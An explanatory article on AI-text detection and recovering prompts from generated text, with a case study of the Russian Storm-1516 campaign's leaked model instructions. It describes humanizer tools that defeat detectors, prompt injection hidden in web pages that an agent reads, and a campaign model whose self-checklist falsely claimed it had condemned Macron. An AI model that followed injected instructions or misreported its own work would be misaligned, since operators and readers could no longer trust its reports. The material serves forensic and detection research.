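# Recovering the prompt behind AI-generated text

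## Generated text and how it is detected

Prompt recovery means trying to infer a prompt from the text a language model wrote in response. It is closely related to AI-text detection, deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Detection is better known, and universities already use it to check student work. Both tasks depend on how a language model turns a prompt into prose.

### How a language model writes

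A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word is usually one token, a rare word several. From the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A standard formula turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or application developer sets. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

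Suppose the text so far is "The council voted to" and only three continuations are in play:

| Next token | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| keep | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| sell | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A low temperature favours the most likely candidate, and near zero the program picks it almost every time. A higher temperature makes the other candidates more likely to be picked. Because the program can pick different words each time, the same prompt gives different texts on different runs. If one run draws "close" and another draws "keep", the model computes the rest of each article from different preceding text, and the two articles can diverge within their first line.

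Developers first train a model on a huge body of text to predict the next token, as Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, explains to readers who give expert evidence about authorship. The result is a base model, which may well continue a question with more questions. A second stage, instruction tuning, turns it into something that answers. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, describe the usual recipe: developers train the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses, then adjust it further towards the responses that people prefer. From then on the model writes a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$ under a prompt $c$:

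$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The prompt appears in every factor of this product, so it can affect every word of the text, and prompt recovery depends on this effect.

A prompt here means everything the model receives before it writes, not just the line a user types. In a chatbot, it usually begins with a system prompt, a standing instruction from the application's developer that users rarely see. The user's instruction follows, often with pasted material such as a press release or an article to rewrite. In a longer conversation, the prompt also includes the earlier turns, with the model's replies. Even the person running the model may not know the whole prompt. For *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), Kirichenko generated 1,079 Russian texts through four services, and the access software for two of the services added its own system prompt,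 which Kirichenko could not reconstruct.

### Four families of detectors

The most familiar kind of detector is a classifier trained on texts of known origin to tell human writing from machine-generated text. It gives each text a score, often between 0 and 1, which the software may convert into a label such as "human", "mixed" or "AI". Pangram, a commercial detector included in most recent tests, is one example.

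Probability-based tests need no labelled examples. They measure how predictable the text is to a second language model whose logits the tester can read. One common measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the words in the text. Machine text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Binoculars, a well-known open detector, compares measurements from two models.

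The weak point is the missing prompt. A sentence about lighthouse keepers' pensions is improbable out of the blue and quite probable after a request for an article on lighthouse keepers' pensions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn-to-Distance*, show the effect on Fast-DetectGPT, another open detector, which separated human news text from machine-rewritten news text well only when it had the prompt. (Some newer detectors, including one by Bao and colleagues, put a generic substitute for the prompt back before scoring.)

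A rewriting test also takes a text and a language model, but the model rewrites the text and the output is the distance between the two versions. In Zhou and colleagues' geometric explanation, rewriting pulls any text towards the region of writing that the model itself produces. Machine text is already there and moves little, while human text moves further. In a check on 400 pairs of answers for *Variation is the Key* (2026), the average distance was about 0.34 for human text and 0.009 for machine text. The baseline in *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) extends the idea to finding the author. Several models rewrite the text, and the one that changes the fewest characters is considered the most likely source. If all of them change a lot, the text is classified as human.

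Watermarks are different because the company running the model has to set them up before it generates the text. The company can bias the next-token probabilities or change the rule for sampling from them (Phan, Dang et al., *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, 2026). One common design uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two groups at each step and adds a small bonus to the logits of one group. The detector uses the key to count the favoured tokens in a text, then measures how unlikely that count would be in unmarked text.

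This gives stronger evidence than resemblance does, but only for models whose owners mark their text, and often only the owner can check for the mark. The mark is also harder to detect in short texts, and paraphrase or translation can weaken it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, covers marking text as well as audio, images and video.

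### Measuring the errors

Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which a text counts as machine-written. Suppose three human texts score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three machine texts score 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.55 flags two of the three machine texts, a true positive rate of 67%, and one of the three human texts, a false positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 flags the same two machine texts and no human texts. Lowering it to 0.4 flags all three machine texts and one human text.

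AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. The six texts make nine such pairs, and the machine text scores higher in all but one, where it scores 0.5 and the human text scores 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

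A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds people need. In tests by Bao and colleagues, the probability-based detector IRM had an average AUROC of 0.949, but it caught 73% of the machine texts when they held false positives to 1%.

The chance that a flagged text is machine-written also depends on how common machine text is. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) imagines 10,000 essays, 1% of them AI-generated, and a detector that catches 95% of the AI essays but wrongly flags 5% of the human ones. It flags 95 AI essays and 495 human essays, so a flagged essay has about a 16% chance of being AI-generated. If half the essays were AI-generated, the chance would be 95%. Better detectors reduce this problem but don't remove it. Phan and colleagues consider a detector that finds 90% of watermarked documents and has a false positive rate of only 0.1%. If one document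 in a thousand is watermarked, then among a million documents the detector flags 900 correctly and 999 wrongly.

### How reliable detection is now

The best detectors are now very accurate on ordinary English prose. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Gemini is a general-purpose Google model and was given only the text and a request to judge it. Of 9,687 English texts reliably known to be human-written, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. General-purpose models acquired this ability recently. On a smaller sample, accuracy in judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

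False-positive results are similar for web pages. In a check for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from a control period. Non-English machine text is harder to detect; in the same study, Pangram caught 71% of it and an open detector caught 36%.

These figures mostly concern text that is wholly human or wholly machine-made, and they are worse for text that mixes the two. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero, another commercial detector, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero rarely labeled them "AI", but its false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels also counted and the required confidence was lower. A detector's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which label it refers to.

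Deliberate rewording is a bigger problem. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested detectors on batches of 30 machine-written articles. Binoculars, on its strict setting, caught 97% of the plain GPT-4o articles but only 13% of a paraphrased batch. Pangram caught every article in both batches, as did a majority vote of five people who often use chatbots for writing.

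Commercial detectors did badly in a later test. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 642 published abstracts. Pangram 3.2 flagged more than 80% of the rewrites and GPTZero more than half. After the rewrites were run through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that alters machine text to get it past detectors, each detector flagged 4% or fewer. The researchers did not check whether the humanized abstracts still made scientific sense, and later versions of Pangram may do better. Still, if an author had a reason to hide the use of AI, a clean result is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

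Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar material. Kirichenko's review of 73 papers includes a test of seven detectors in which the share of machine-written text caught at a 1% false positive rate fell as low as zero on new subjects and new models. Kirichenko's own experiment suggests that this can happen when a detector scores well on a benchmark by learning how the benchmark was assembled. A classifier given only the name of each text's platform had a median AUROC of 1.0, because the human and machine texts came from different platforms. On new platforms, it typically labelled every human text as machine-written.

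Some people's writing looks machine-made because of the conditions they write under. In the best-known case, a 2023 study described by Schnell, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Many of the essays had low perplexity because they used plain vocabulary and familiar constructions. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 12%, so machine help made the essays look more human. Current detectors are better, but they may still wrongly flag formal prose more often. Kirichenko's main classifier wrongly flagged a median of 6.6% of human academic texts, compared with 3.8% of all human texts, though the study's design could not separate the effect of formality from that of genre.

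Detection rates also vary by field. In the study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts and 2% of recent chemistry abstracts. Some of those theologians may have used AI. Neither commercial detector flagged any original abstract from 2013–15.

The wording of the prompt also affects how detectors score machine-generated text. Kirichenko gave the same models the same 45 tasks under different prompts, including a neutral one and one that asked them to avoid typical features of machine writing. Four detection methods then scored the results. Three rated the texts from the second prompt as less machine-like, while the fourth, a language model acting as judge, rated them as more machine-like. Every text was machine-generated, so these differences came from the prompt alone.

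### What a correct verdict leaves out

Even a detector that made no mistakes would only label a text "human" or "AI". Schnell points out that a finished text can have a long history of requests, drafts and revisions, which this label leaves out. Some recent work recovers a little more information. Desai and colleagues had models judge separately who supplied the ideas and who wrote the prose, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. However, a reader who knows which company's model wrote a text still doesn't know what the user asked for.

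Suppose a detector correctly flags a news story about a dockworkers' strike as AI-generated. Someone may have typed a one-line request and left the model to fill in the rest, pasted in the port company's press release and asked for a rewrite, or told the model to make the union look violent while keeping a neutral tone. Even a perfect detector returns the same verdict in each case, so its user still does not know the model's task, its source material or the slant someone told it to take.

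## What prompt recovery asks for and how it differs from detection

A researcher has a text $y$, such as the story about the dockworkers' strike, and assumes that a language model $f$, called the forward model, wrote it. The task is to find a prompt $x$ that $f$ could have answered with $y$.

### The formal definition

Many different prompts can lead a model to much the same text, so Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, define the possible answers as a set. (PTP stands for previous-token prediction, their method of training an inverse model to work backwards from a text to its prompt.) In simpler notation than theirs, the set is

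$$X(y) = \{\, x : D(f(x),\, y) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $x$ can be any finite sequence of tokens from the model's vocabulary, so the candidates include every prompt a person could type and many meaningless strings. $f(x)$ is the probability distribution over the texts that the model might write in response to $x$, and $D$ compares this distribution with $y$. A prompt belongs to the set if the result is at most $\varepsilon$, a tolerance that the researcher chooses. Finding any member of the set counts as success.

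Suhail and colleagues call $D$ a similarity measure and give token overlap as an example, but the inequality only makes sense if $D$ is a distance, which is small when two texts are alike. If $D$ were a similarity score, the set would contain the prompts whose outputs are least like $y$.

Suppose the distance is the share of the strike article's words that are missing from the text a prompt produces, averaged over several runs. A prompt for a news report that makes the strikers look violent scores 0.35, one for a plain report on the strike scores 0.55, and one for a bread recipe scores 0.95. With a tolerance of 0.4, only the first prompt is in the set. If the tolerance is raised to 0.6, the second is in the set too, so the set no longer separates the prompt that asks for the slant from the one that doesn't.

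A very strict tolerance can exclude the original prompt, because sampling makes the same prompt produce different articles. If those articles have an average distance of 0.33 from the published one, a tolerance of 0.3 excludes the prompt that produced it. A prompt that contains the whole article and tells the model to copy it will pass almost any test. It satisfies the definition but is useless, so a researcher also has to consider whether someone would plausibly have written the prompt.

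Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, instead look for a recovered prompt $p'$ that minimises $d(p, p')$, its distance from the original prompt $p$. Under this definition, a prompt that makes the model write a nearly identical article can still be a poor answer if it differs from what the person typed. The definition fits the historical question better, but $p$ is unknown in a real investigation, so researchers can compute $d(p, p')$ only in experiments where they already have the original prompts.

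The evidence available for recovering a prompt also varies. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) first stated the problem formally, and their main method uses the model's next-token probabilities. They expected one set of probabilities to hold much more information about the prompt than a single text would. In *DORY*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2024) use the text together with the probabilities of its tokens. Someone who finds the strike article on a website has text-only access, so they can't infer much about their chances from a result that relied on probabilities.

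### An answer that can be partly right

Detection has a much simpler output than prompt recovery. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) formally defines detection as assigning one of two labels. Some recent work uses more labels. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four: human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement, and fully AI-generated. *D2C-Routing* (2026) also uses four, but they record separately whether the content and the wording came from a person or an AI.

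A label of this kind can reveal something about the prompt. In Desai and colleagues' scheme, a text's ideas are what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation. If a detector correctly finds human ideas in AI prose, a person must have given the model those ideas, perhaps as notes or a complete draft. For the strike article, this would suggest that the claims of violence came from a person, but it would not show what that person told the model to do with them.

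A prompt recovery method has no list of labels to choose from. The small model that Suhail and colleagues use in most of their tests has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{103}$ different prompts of 20 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. A wrong answer can also have only small errors, so a useful evaluation has to give credit for the parts that are right.

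*PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt as a list of instructions and measures recovery with two rates. The coverage rate is the share of original instructions that appear in the recovered list, and the hallucination rate is the share of recovered instructions that match nothing in the original. A language model judges whether two instructions match, meaning that they say the same thing even if the wording differs.

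Suppose the strike article's prompt contained five instructions: write a news report, cover the dockworkers' strike, address local readers, make the union look violent and keep a neutral tone. A recovery method returns four: write a news report, cover the strike, keep a neutral tone and stress the cost to shipping companies. It found three of the five instructions, a coverage rate of 60%, and one of the four it returned was not in the prompt, a hallucination rate of 25%. Both rates count every instruction equally, so they look respectable even though the method missed the instruction to make the union look violent, which would matter most to an investigator.

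The risk of recovering invented instructions is particularly high when only one text is available. Li and Klabjan asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to recover a prompt from a single answer about start-up ideas. The recovered prompt mentioned customer service, data analytics and cybersecurity, which were all in the answer but not in the original prompt. When they supplied five answers to the same prompt, the recovered prompt no longer mentioned customer service or data analytics. An investigator with one news article can't make this comparison. If the article describes an injured security guard, the person who wrote the prompt may have asked for that detail, or the model may have made it up.

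The line between implied and invented instructions is not always clear either. PRISM sometimes outputs an instruction that the prompt never stated, such as "be polite". Gressel and colleagues do not count this as a hallucination if human annotators find clear support for it in the prompt, the context or the generated text. This standard is reasonable for describing what guided the model, but too generous for establishing what a person typed.

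### Four levels of success

How much of the prompt someone needs depends on what they want to do with it. Suppose the original prompt behind the strike article was: "Write a 400-word news report about the dockworkers' strike for local readers. Make the union look violent, but keep the tone neutral." There are four useful levels of success:

| Level | Successful answer for the strike article | Main use |
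|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | The original prompt, word for word | Matching the article to a particular record or prompt |
| Functionally equivalent prompt | "Draft a short local story on the port strike. Sound impartial, but portray the strikers as dangerous." | Producing similar texts, or finding prompts to block |
| Task with its constraints | A news report for local readers, hostile to the union and neutral in tone | Understanding what the article was meant to do |
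| Topic | The dockworkers' strike | Sorting a large collection of texts |

Exact wording matters when the words are evidence. An investigator might want to match the article to a prompt in someone's chat history, or a company might suspect that a competitor has copied a prompt it sells. Exact recovery is also the most technically demanding level. Suhail and colleagues note that recovering the exact tokens requires access to the forward model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, while recovering the meaning does not. Anyone who has reached only a lower level should not quote the recovered prompt as what a person typed.

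For some purposes, a recovered prompt only needs to be functionally equivalent to the original. Li and Klabjan give the example of recovering the prompt behind a good marketing plan and adapting it to another product. Suhail and colleagues suggest that if a model gives an undesirable answer, its operator could look for a range of prompts that lead to that answer and block them.

The difference between the original prompt and a functionally equivalent one matters a great deal when the question is about intent. "Write up the port company's account of the strike as a news story" might produce much the same article as a prompt that orders the model to make the union look violent, because the company's account is hostile to the union. Two people with different intentions can therefore get the same behaviour from the model.

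For fabricated news, the task and its constraints are usually the right target. In *Uncovering Hidden Intentions*, Give, Zaoral and Bruno (2024) wanted to go beyond detection and learn about the intentions of the people who have such texts written. In one of their examples, an article opens by praising France and then calls it the worst country in the world. The recovered prompt is a request for an article on exactly that theme. Recovering the task and its constraints can also help determine responsibility for harmful content, one of the uses that Gao and colleagues propose for prompt recovery. Responsibility depends partly on whether a person requested the harmful part or the model added it.

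Recovering the topic alone rarely helps an investigator much. Anyone who reads the strike article's headline already knows the topic, and it would be the same if the article were fair. Topics are useful for organising thousands of texts, but ordinary software can find them without recovering any prompts. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) grouped 2,646 articles from a pro-Russian influence campaign in this way.

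### Tasks that resemble prompt recovery

Model authorship attribution is the separate problem of identifying which model wrote a text. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt as one of the background conditions that can affect a text, along with its subject and other material available to the model. Their system, ATLAS, learns how each of five model families tends to write. It then checks which family makes each token of a new text most probable and combines the results. They gave all five families the same prompts when building their test, so differences between prompts could not identify the model.

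A recovery method has to find the prompt, which a good attribution system should ignore as far as possible. ATLAS named the right model family for 98% of texts in new genres, even though the researchers had also changed the system prompt. Accuracy fell to 84% when they used newer versions of the models instead.

The two tasks are still connected, because prompt recovery is defined relative to a particular forward model. A researcher who wants to test a recovered prompt by regeneration needs to know which model to run, and some models are easier to identify than others. Desai and colleagues report their best attribution results for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but accuracy was at most 35% for the other eight companies in their test. The models they tested usually misidentified Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as Claude.

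Prompt optimisation also produces a prompt, but it aims to find one that works well. AutoPrompt, an early system from 2020, searched for prompts that would make a model perform set tasks. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) describes its successors, which generate candidate prompts, measure how well each performs and use the results to choose or modify the next candidates. Finding a better prompt than the one a person wrote counts as a success in optimisation but as an error in recovery, which aims to find the original.

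The same search techniques can recover prompts if the score measures how well a prompt explains existing text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) includes an experiment in which a model was instructed to answer only with numbers made of the digits 6 and 7. Several optimisers then searched for a prompt that would make the resulting dataset of answers probable. Three of them found prompts that mentioned the digits in all five runs. One prompt began "You are a text generator that only uses the digits 6 and 7". However, the instruction was unusually easy to see in the answers, and the optimisers had a whole dataset of answers to work with.

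Security researchers often use "prompt recovery" or "prompt extraction" to mean obtaining an application's hidden system prompt. They can usually question the running application repeatedly, including with questions designed to make it repeat its instructions. Someone with a finished article can't question the application that wrote it. An investigator also usually wants the instruction behind one text, whereas a system prompt applies to everything the application writes. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) notes that most earlier studies examine whether attackers can recover or override system prompts, not what the prompts contain.

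Li and Klabjan use ordinary outputs to recover both user prompts and system prompts, and the security literature's general term, language model inversion, covers both. A system prompt can also slant an individual article. If a website's standing instruction is to criticise unions, a user may only have to type "port strike" to get an article that criticises the union. A recovered instruction to criticise the union would then be correct, but attributing it to that user would be wrong.

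(Two other security problems have similar-sounding aims. Model stealing tries to copy a model by querying it, and membership inference asks whether a particular text was in its training data. Neither concerns the prompt behind a given text.)

Instruction backtranslation comes closest to prompt recovery in its mechanics. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a language model write instructions for existing human-written web pages. They then trained a stronger model on the best pairs of instruction and page. *HSS-Synth* (2026) describes a later version that also invents a persona for the person making the request. A model then answers the invented instruction, and the system keeps the pair only if this answer is consistent with the original document.

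That check is a form of regeneration, and an instruction can pass it even if no prompt ever existed. The same method could produce a convincing instruction for a report that a journalist wrote in 1985, so a convincing instruction for the strike article is not evidence that a machine wrote it.

### Where the task stops fitting

Some texts contain too little information to identify the prompt behind them. Morris and colleagues give the example of the output "Bogota", which suggests a question about the capital of Colombia but could equally answer one about where a traveller's flight landed. Give and colleagues left several types of question out of their dataset for this reason, noting that there is no point in looking for the prompt behind a bare "Yes".

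Rewritten articles pose a different problem, because most of the prompt may be source material. If the person behind the strike article pasted in a press release, recovering the full prompt would mean reconstructing the press release, including everything the model left out. Even the instruction is hard to isolate, since the claims of violence might come from the press release and the person may have asked only for a shorter version. Rewriting does occur in practice. A checklist accidentally left in one of the articles that Icard and colleagues studied shows that the model was rewriting an existing article to follow a set of political instructions.

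Recovering a prompt is much easier when the investigator has the source text. *StyleRec* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of original sentences and their rewritten versions, and the researcher has to recover the instruction behind each rewrite. The instructions cover 33 styles, such as an informal tone or the manner of a policeman. A 2024 public contest, described in the competitor's notes *Business Understanding*, also supplied both versions. Results from these tests apply to the strike article only if the investigator has found the press release. The investigator could then compare the two documents to see whether the model added the violence or copied it.

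Long conversations make the idea of a single instruction less useful. In the writing sessions measured for *CoWriter* (2026), which lasted a little over an hour on average, people sent about 17 messages and revised the document themselves about 24 times with a baseline tool, compared with about 22 messages and 15 revisions with the experimental one. *MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of how well models handle conversations, notes that users often change their minds and return to earlier versions. An instruction that someone gave and later withdrew may leave no trace. The best realistic result is a summary of what the user asked for over the whole conversation, and it should be presented as a summary.

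Sometimes no conversation corresponds to the finished text. *Look Before You Prompt, and After* (2026) reports interviews with 17 people, mostly technical writers, who had used language models to write software tutorials. They assembled their drafts from parts of many responses, sometimes prompting separately for each section. A recovery method could still produce one prompt for the whole tutorial, but nobody gave a model that prompt.

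Human editing creates a smaller version of the same difficulty. The definition assumes that $f$ wrote $y$, but the published text may be an altered version of $y$. If an editor adds a paragraph about broken windows to the strike article, a recovery method may treat the windows as part of the request. If the editor removes the most hostile paragraph, the method may miss the slant. Some of the model's contribution can survive even complete rewording. In a small sample tested by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised AI ideas in 98% of stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, although Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. Recognising where the ideas came from is still much easier than recovering the prompt behind them.

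Agents, which carry out tasks by reading documents and using software tools, may have no single prompt either. Gressel and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions can come from its system prompt, the user, the documents it reads and the output of its tools. They propose recovering all the instructions active while the model writes. PRISM does this from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces each token. It scored 0.754 out of 1 on a combined measure of coverage and accuracy, against 0.532 for the best alternative. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a reader who has only a suspicious article can't use it.

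Some of those instructions may not come from the agent's user. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material that the agent will read, such as a web page. If an agent researching the port strike opens a page with a hidden order to blame the union, it may follow that order. Even if a recovery method correctly identified the order, an investigator could wrongly attribute it to the user.

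## What an instruction reveals about fabricated content

The strike article is an invented example, but investigators know some of the instructions behind a real campaign because the people running it accidentally published them with the articles.

### The Storm-1516 campaign

Storm-1516 is a Russian influence operation that spreads false stories about Ukraine and the governments that support it. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, has traced it to at least August 2023 and analysed 77 of its operations up to March 2025. The campaign publishes largely through CopyCop, a network of websites that pose as local newspapers or copy real news organisations. Insikt Group, a research team at the security company Recorded Future, reports in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that the operators created more than 300 of these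 sites between January and September 2025. Shandra (2026) reports in *A Russian disinformation campaign cloned Euromaidan Press to blame Ukraine* that in October 2026 the campaign copied a Ukrainian news site and used the copy to blame Ukraine for a Russian strike on the city of Kramatorsk.

Insikt Group thinks John Mark Dougan, a former US sheriff's deputy living in Russia, very likely runs the sites with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Much of what the sites publish is real news that a language model has rewritten, often with a political slant. This material makes each site look like a working newspaper. The operators mix in fabricated scandals, most of which people seem to prepare themselves. In July 2025, for example, they used a site imitating the broadcaster France Télévisions to claim that the French government had sold its controlling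 stake in the energy company EDF to a Ukrainian deputy prime minister.

For *Propaganda Forensics*, published in August 2026, Icard and colleagues collected 2,646 French articles, dated December 2024 to December 2025, from 84 of the campaign's sites. The sites were going offline as investigators exposed them, so the collection contains only what the researchers could still reach. For comparison, they used 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects from the same period, supplied by the newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France. They point out that studies of persuasion usually have to infer an author's intent from the finished text, without access to the operator's instructions to the model.

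### Instructions published by mistake

The campaign was already leaking instructions in 2024. Insikt Group's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes more than 90 articles on a single site that contained the same request for a model to rewrite an article "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration" and in favour of working-class French citizens. All took their information from two French outlets, La Croix and TV5Monde.

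Another leaked passage was a model's note on its own work. It listed Donald Trump, Ron DeSantis, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Russia among those it had presented positively, and Joe Biden, the Democrats and big corporations among those it had presented negatively. The note is weaker evidence than the request, which is the operator's actual instruction, because a model can describe its instructions incorrectly.

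To find leaks in the French articles, Icard and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each one and label any passage that looked like a trace of the generation process. Each flagged article received one label, for its most prominent kind of leak:

| Type of leak | Articles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comments by the model on its task | 115 | A note that the original article does not mention Macron |
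| Personas | 81 | A claim to be an expert with over 30 years of experience |
| Stray English | 42 | "Toutef however", a French word for "however" that breaks off into the English one |

In total, leaks appear in 238 articles, or about 9% of the collection, and on 50 of the 84 sites. The researchers did not check the labels against human judgements, so they treat the counts as approximate.

The comments are the best evidence of what the instructions were. A note that the source doesn't mention Macron makes little sense unless the prompt asked for something about Macron. The personas probably come from prompts that gave the model a role, but most of them appeared on one site, so they are weak evidence about the campaign as a whole. The English passages are good evidence that a machine was involved, but we can infer almost nothing about the prompts from them.

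The most informative leak is a checklist at the top of an article about the Jeffrey Epstein scandal. In the checklist, the model reported whether it had followed each of ten instructions. It had to extract the source article, rewrite it in French, and make the new version different while preserving the original's essence and characters. It was not to mention other media. It had to condemn Macron, the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, focus on France's economic problems if the source mentioned them, and talk about Vladimir Putin positively. The last instruction was not to write about people whom the source did not mention.

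The checklist shows whether the article's praise of Putin came from the source, the model or the operator, which a reader couldn't tell from the article alone. It also lists four publications whose mentions the model removed, including the French magazine Le Point, and an investigator could search these for the original story. The instruction to make the text different suggests that the operator wanted to hide the copying.

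In the checklist, the model marked the instruction about the French economy as not applicable because the source did not discuss it. Someone writing a prompt for this article alone would have had no reason to include that instruction, so the operator was probably using one template for many articles.

Icard and colleagues found these instructions in the published text, so they didn't have to infer them. The case shows why an instruction is worth having, but it is not evidence that any method could have recovered this one. The other 2,408 articles have no flagged leak, so an investigator who wanted their instructions would have to infer them or assume that the same template applied.

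### How well the checklist matches the articles

Icard and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing the checklist with features they had measured across both collections:

| Instructions | Measure | Press | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the source; make it different but keep its essence | Articles sharing more than half their sentences with another article | 2.5% | 10% |
| Don't mention other media | Quotation score | .32 | .11 |
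| Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership | Subjectivity | .48 | .54 |
| The same three instructions | Objectivity | .74 | .55 |
| Focus on French economic problems | Negativity from start to end of article | Lower, stable | Higher, rising |
| Talk about Putin positively | Not measured | | |
| Don't write about people the source doesn't mention | Not measured | | |

The quotation score is the share of an article's sentences that contain a quotation, and it averaged about one in three for the press articles and one in nine for the campaign's. A program calculated the subjectivity and objectivity scores using lists of vague and subjective words and counts of names, dates and figures. The campaign articles scored as more negative with all three language models and with a word list, although the rise in negativity towards the end depends mainly on one of the models.

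All the measured differences run in the direction you would expect from the checklist, but the match is loose. An article can quote a minister without mentioning another news outlet, so a low quotation score isn't a direct result of the fourth instruction. The subjectivity measure counts opinionated words about anyone, while the instructions name particular targets. Comparing how the two collections describe Macron and Zelensky would be a better test.

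Propaganda can also have these features without this checklist. Icard and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 articles from another propaganda collection, in which 35% gave adequate sources, compared with 80% of mainstream articles. Their own two collections differ in author, purpose and publisher, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects. They argue that the checklist partly solves the problem because it states some of the same aims explicitly. That is reasonable for the article containing the checklist, but applying it to all 84 sites assumes that the sites shared a template, which the many comments about similar constraints make plausible.

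Even the article under the checklist does not match it completely. The model reported adding a direct condemnation of Macron that began "We firmly oppose". In the full article, which Icard and colleagues reproduce, those words introduce a criticism of conspiracy theories. The article never mentions Macron or France. It does praise Putin, and it makes some rather vague criticisms of Zelensky and Ukraine's military reforms.

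If an investigator had removed the checklist and given the rest of the article to a recovery method, the method might have found the instruction to praise Putin. But the remaining text contained no evidence of the instruction to condemn Macron, so a correct answer would have been a guess based on what is generally known about the campaign.

### The attempt to identify the model

Icard and colleagues also tried to find out which model had written the articles. Insikt Group had suggested versions of Llama 3, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. Two of the three most likely candidates were Dolphin and Lexi, "uncensored" versions that other developers altered to refuse fewer requests.

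The researchers used RAIDAR, a rewriting test based on the idea that a model changes machine-written text less than human text. If one of the suspected models wrote the campaign's articles, it should change them less than it changes the press articles. They had seven models rewrite every article in both collections seven times, with simple requests such as "Polish this text in French", and scored each result:

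$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(t_1,t_2)}{\max(|t_1|,|t_2|)}$$

Here $t_1$ is the original text, $t_2$ is the rewritten text, and the vertical bars stand for length in characters. $\text{lev}$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Identical texts score 1. Changing "strike" to "strikes" takes one insertion, and the longer word has seven letters, so the score is $1 - 1/7$, or about 0.86.

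| Rewriting model | Suspected? | Which articles it changed less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | Campaign |
| Dolphin | Yes | Campaign |
| Lexi | Yes | Campaign |
| Mistral | No | Campaign, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr | No | Campaign |
| Qwen2 | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 | No | Press |

All three suspected models behaved as predicted, but so did Mistral and Zephyr, which is based on a Mistral model. Icard and colleagues conclude that the test supports the Llama 3 hypothesis and that Mistral models may also have been involved. They also suggest that the two model families may leave similar traces.

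The test is better at showing that the two collections differ than at identifying which model wrote the articles. The researchers consider the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 results consistent with those models not having written the articles, but Mistral, which nobody suspected either, had the strongest result. The true author could also be a model they didn't test. Testing more candidates would take a lot of computing time, since each of the seven took about 95 hours on average on a powerful graphics processor.

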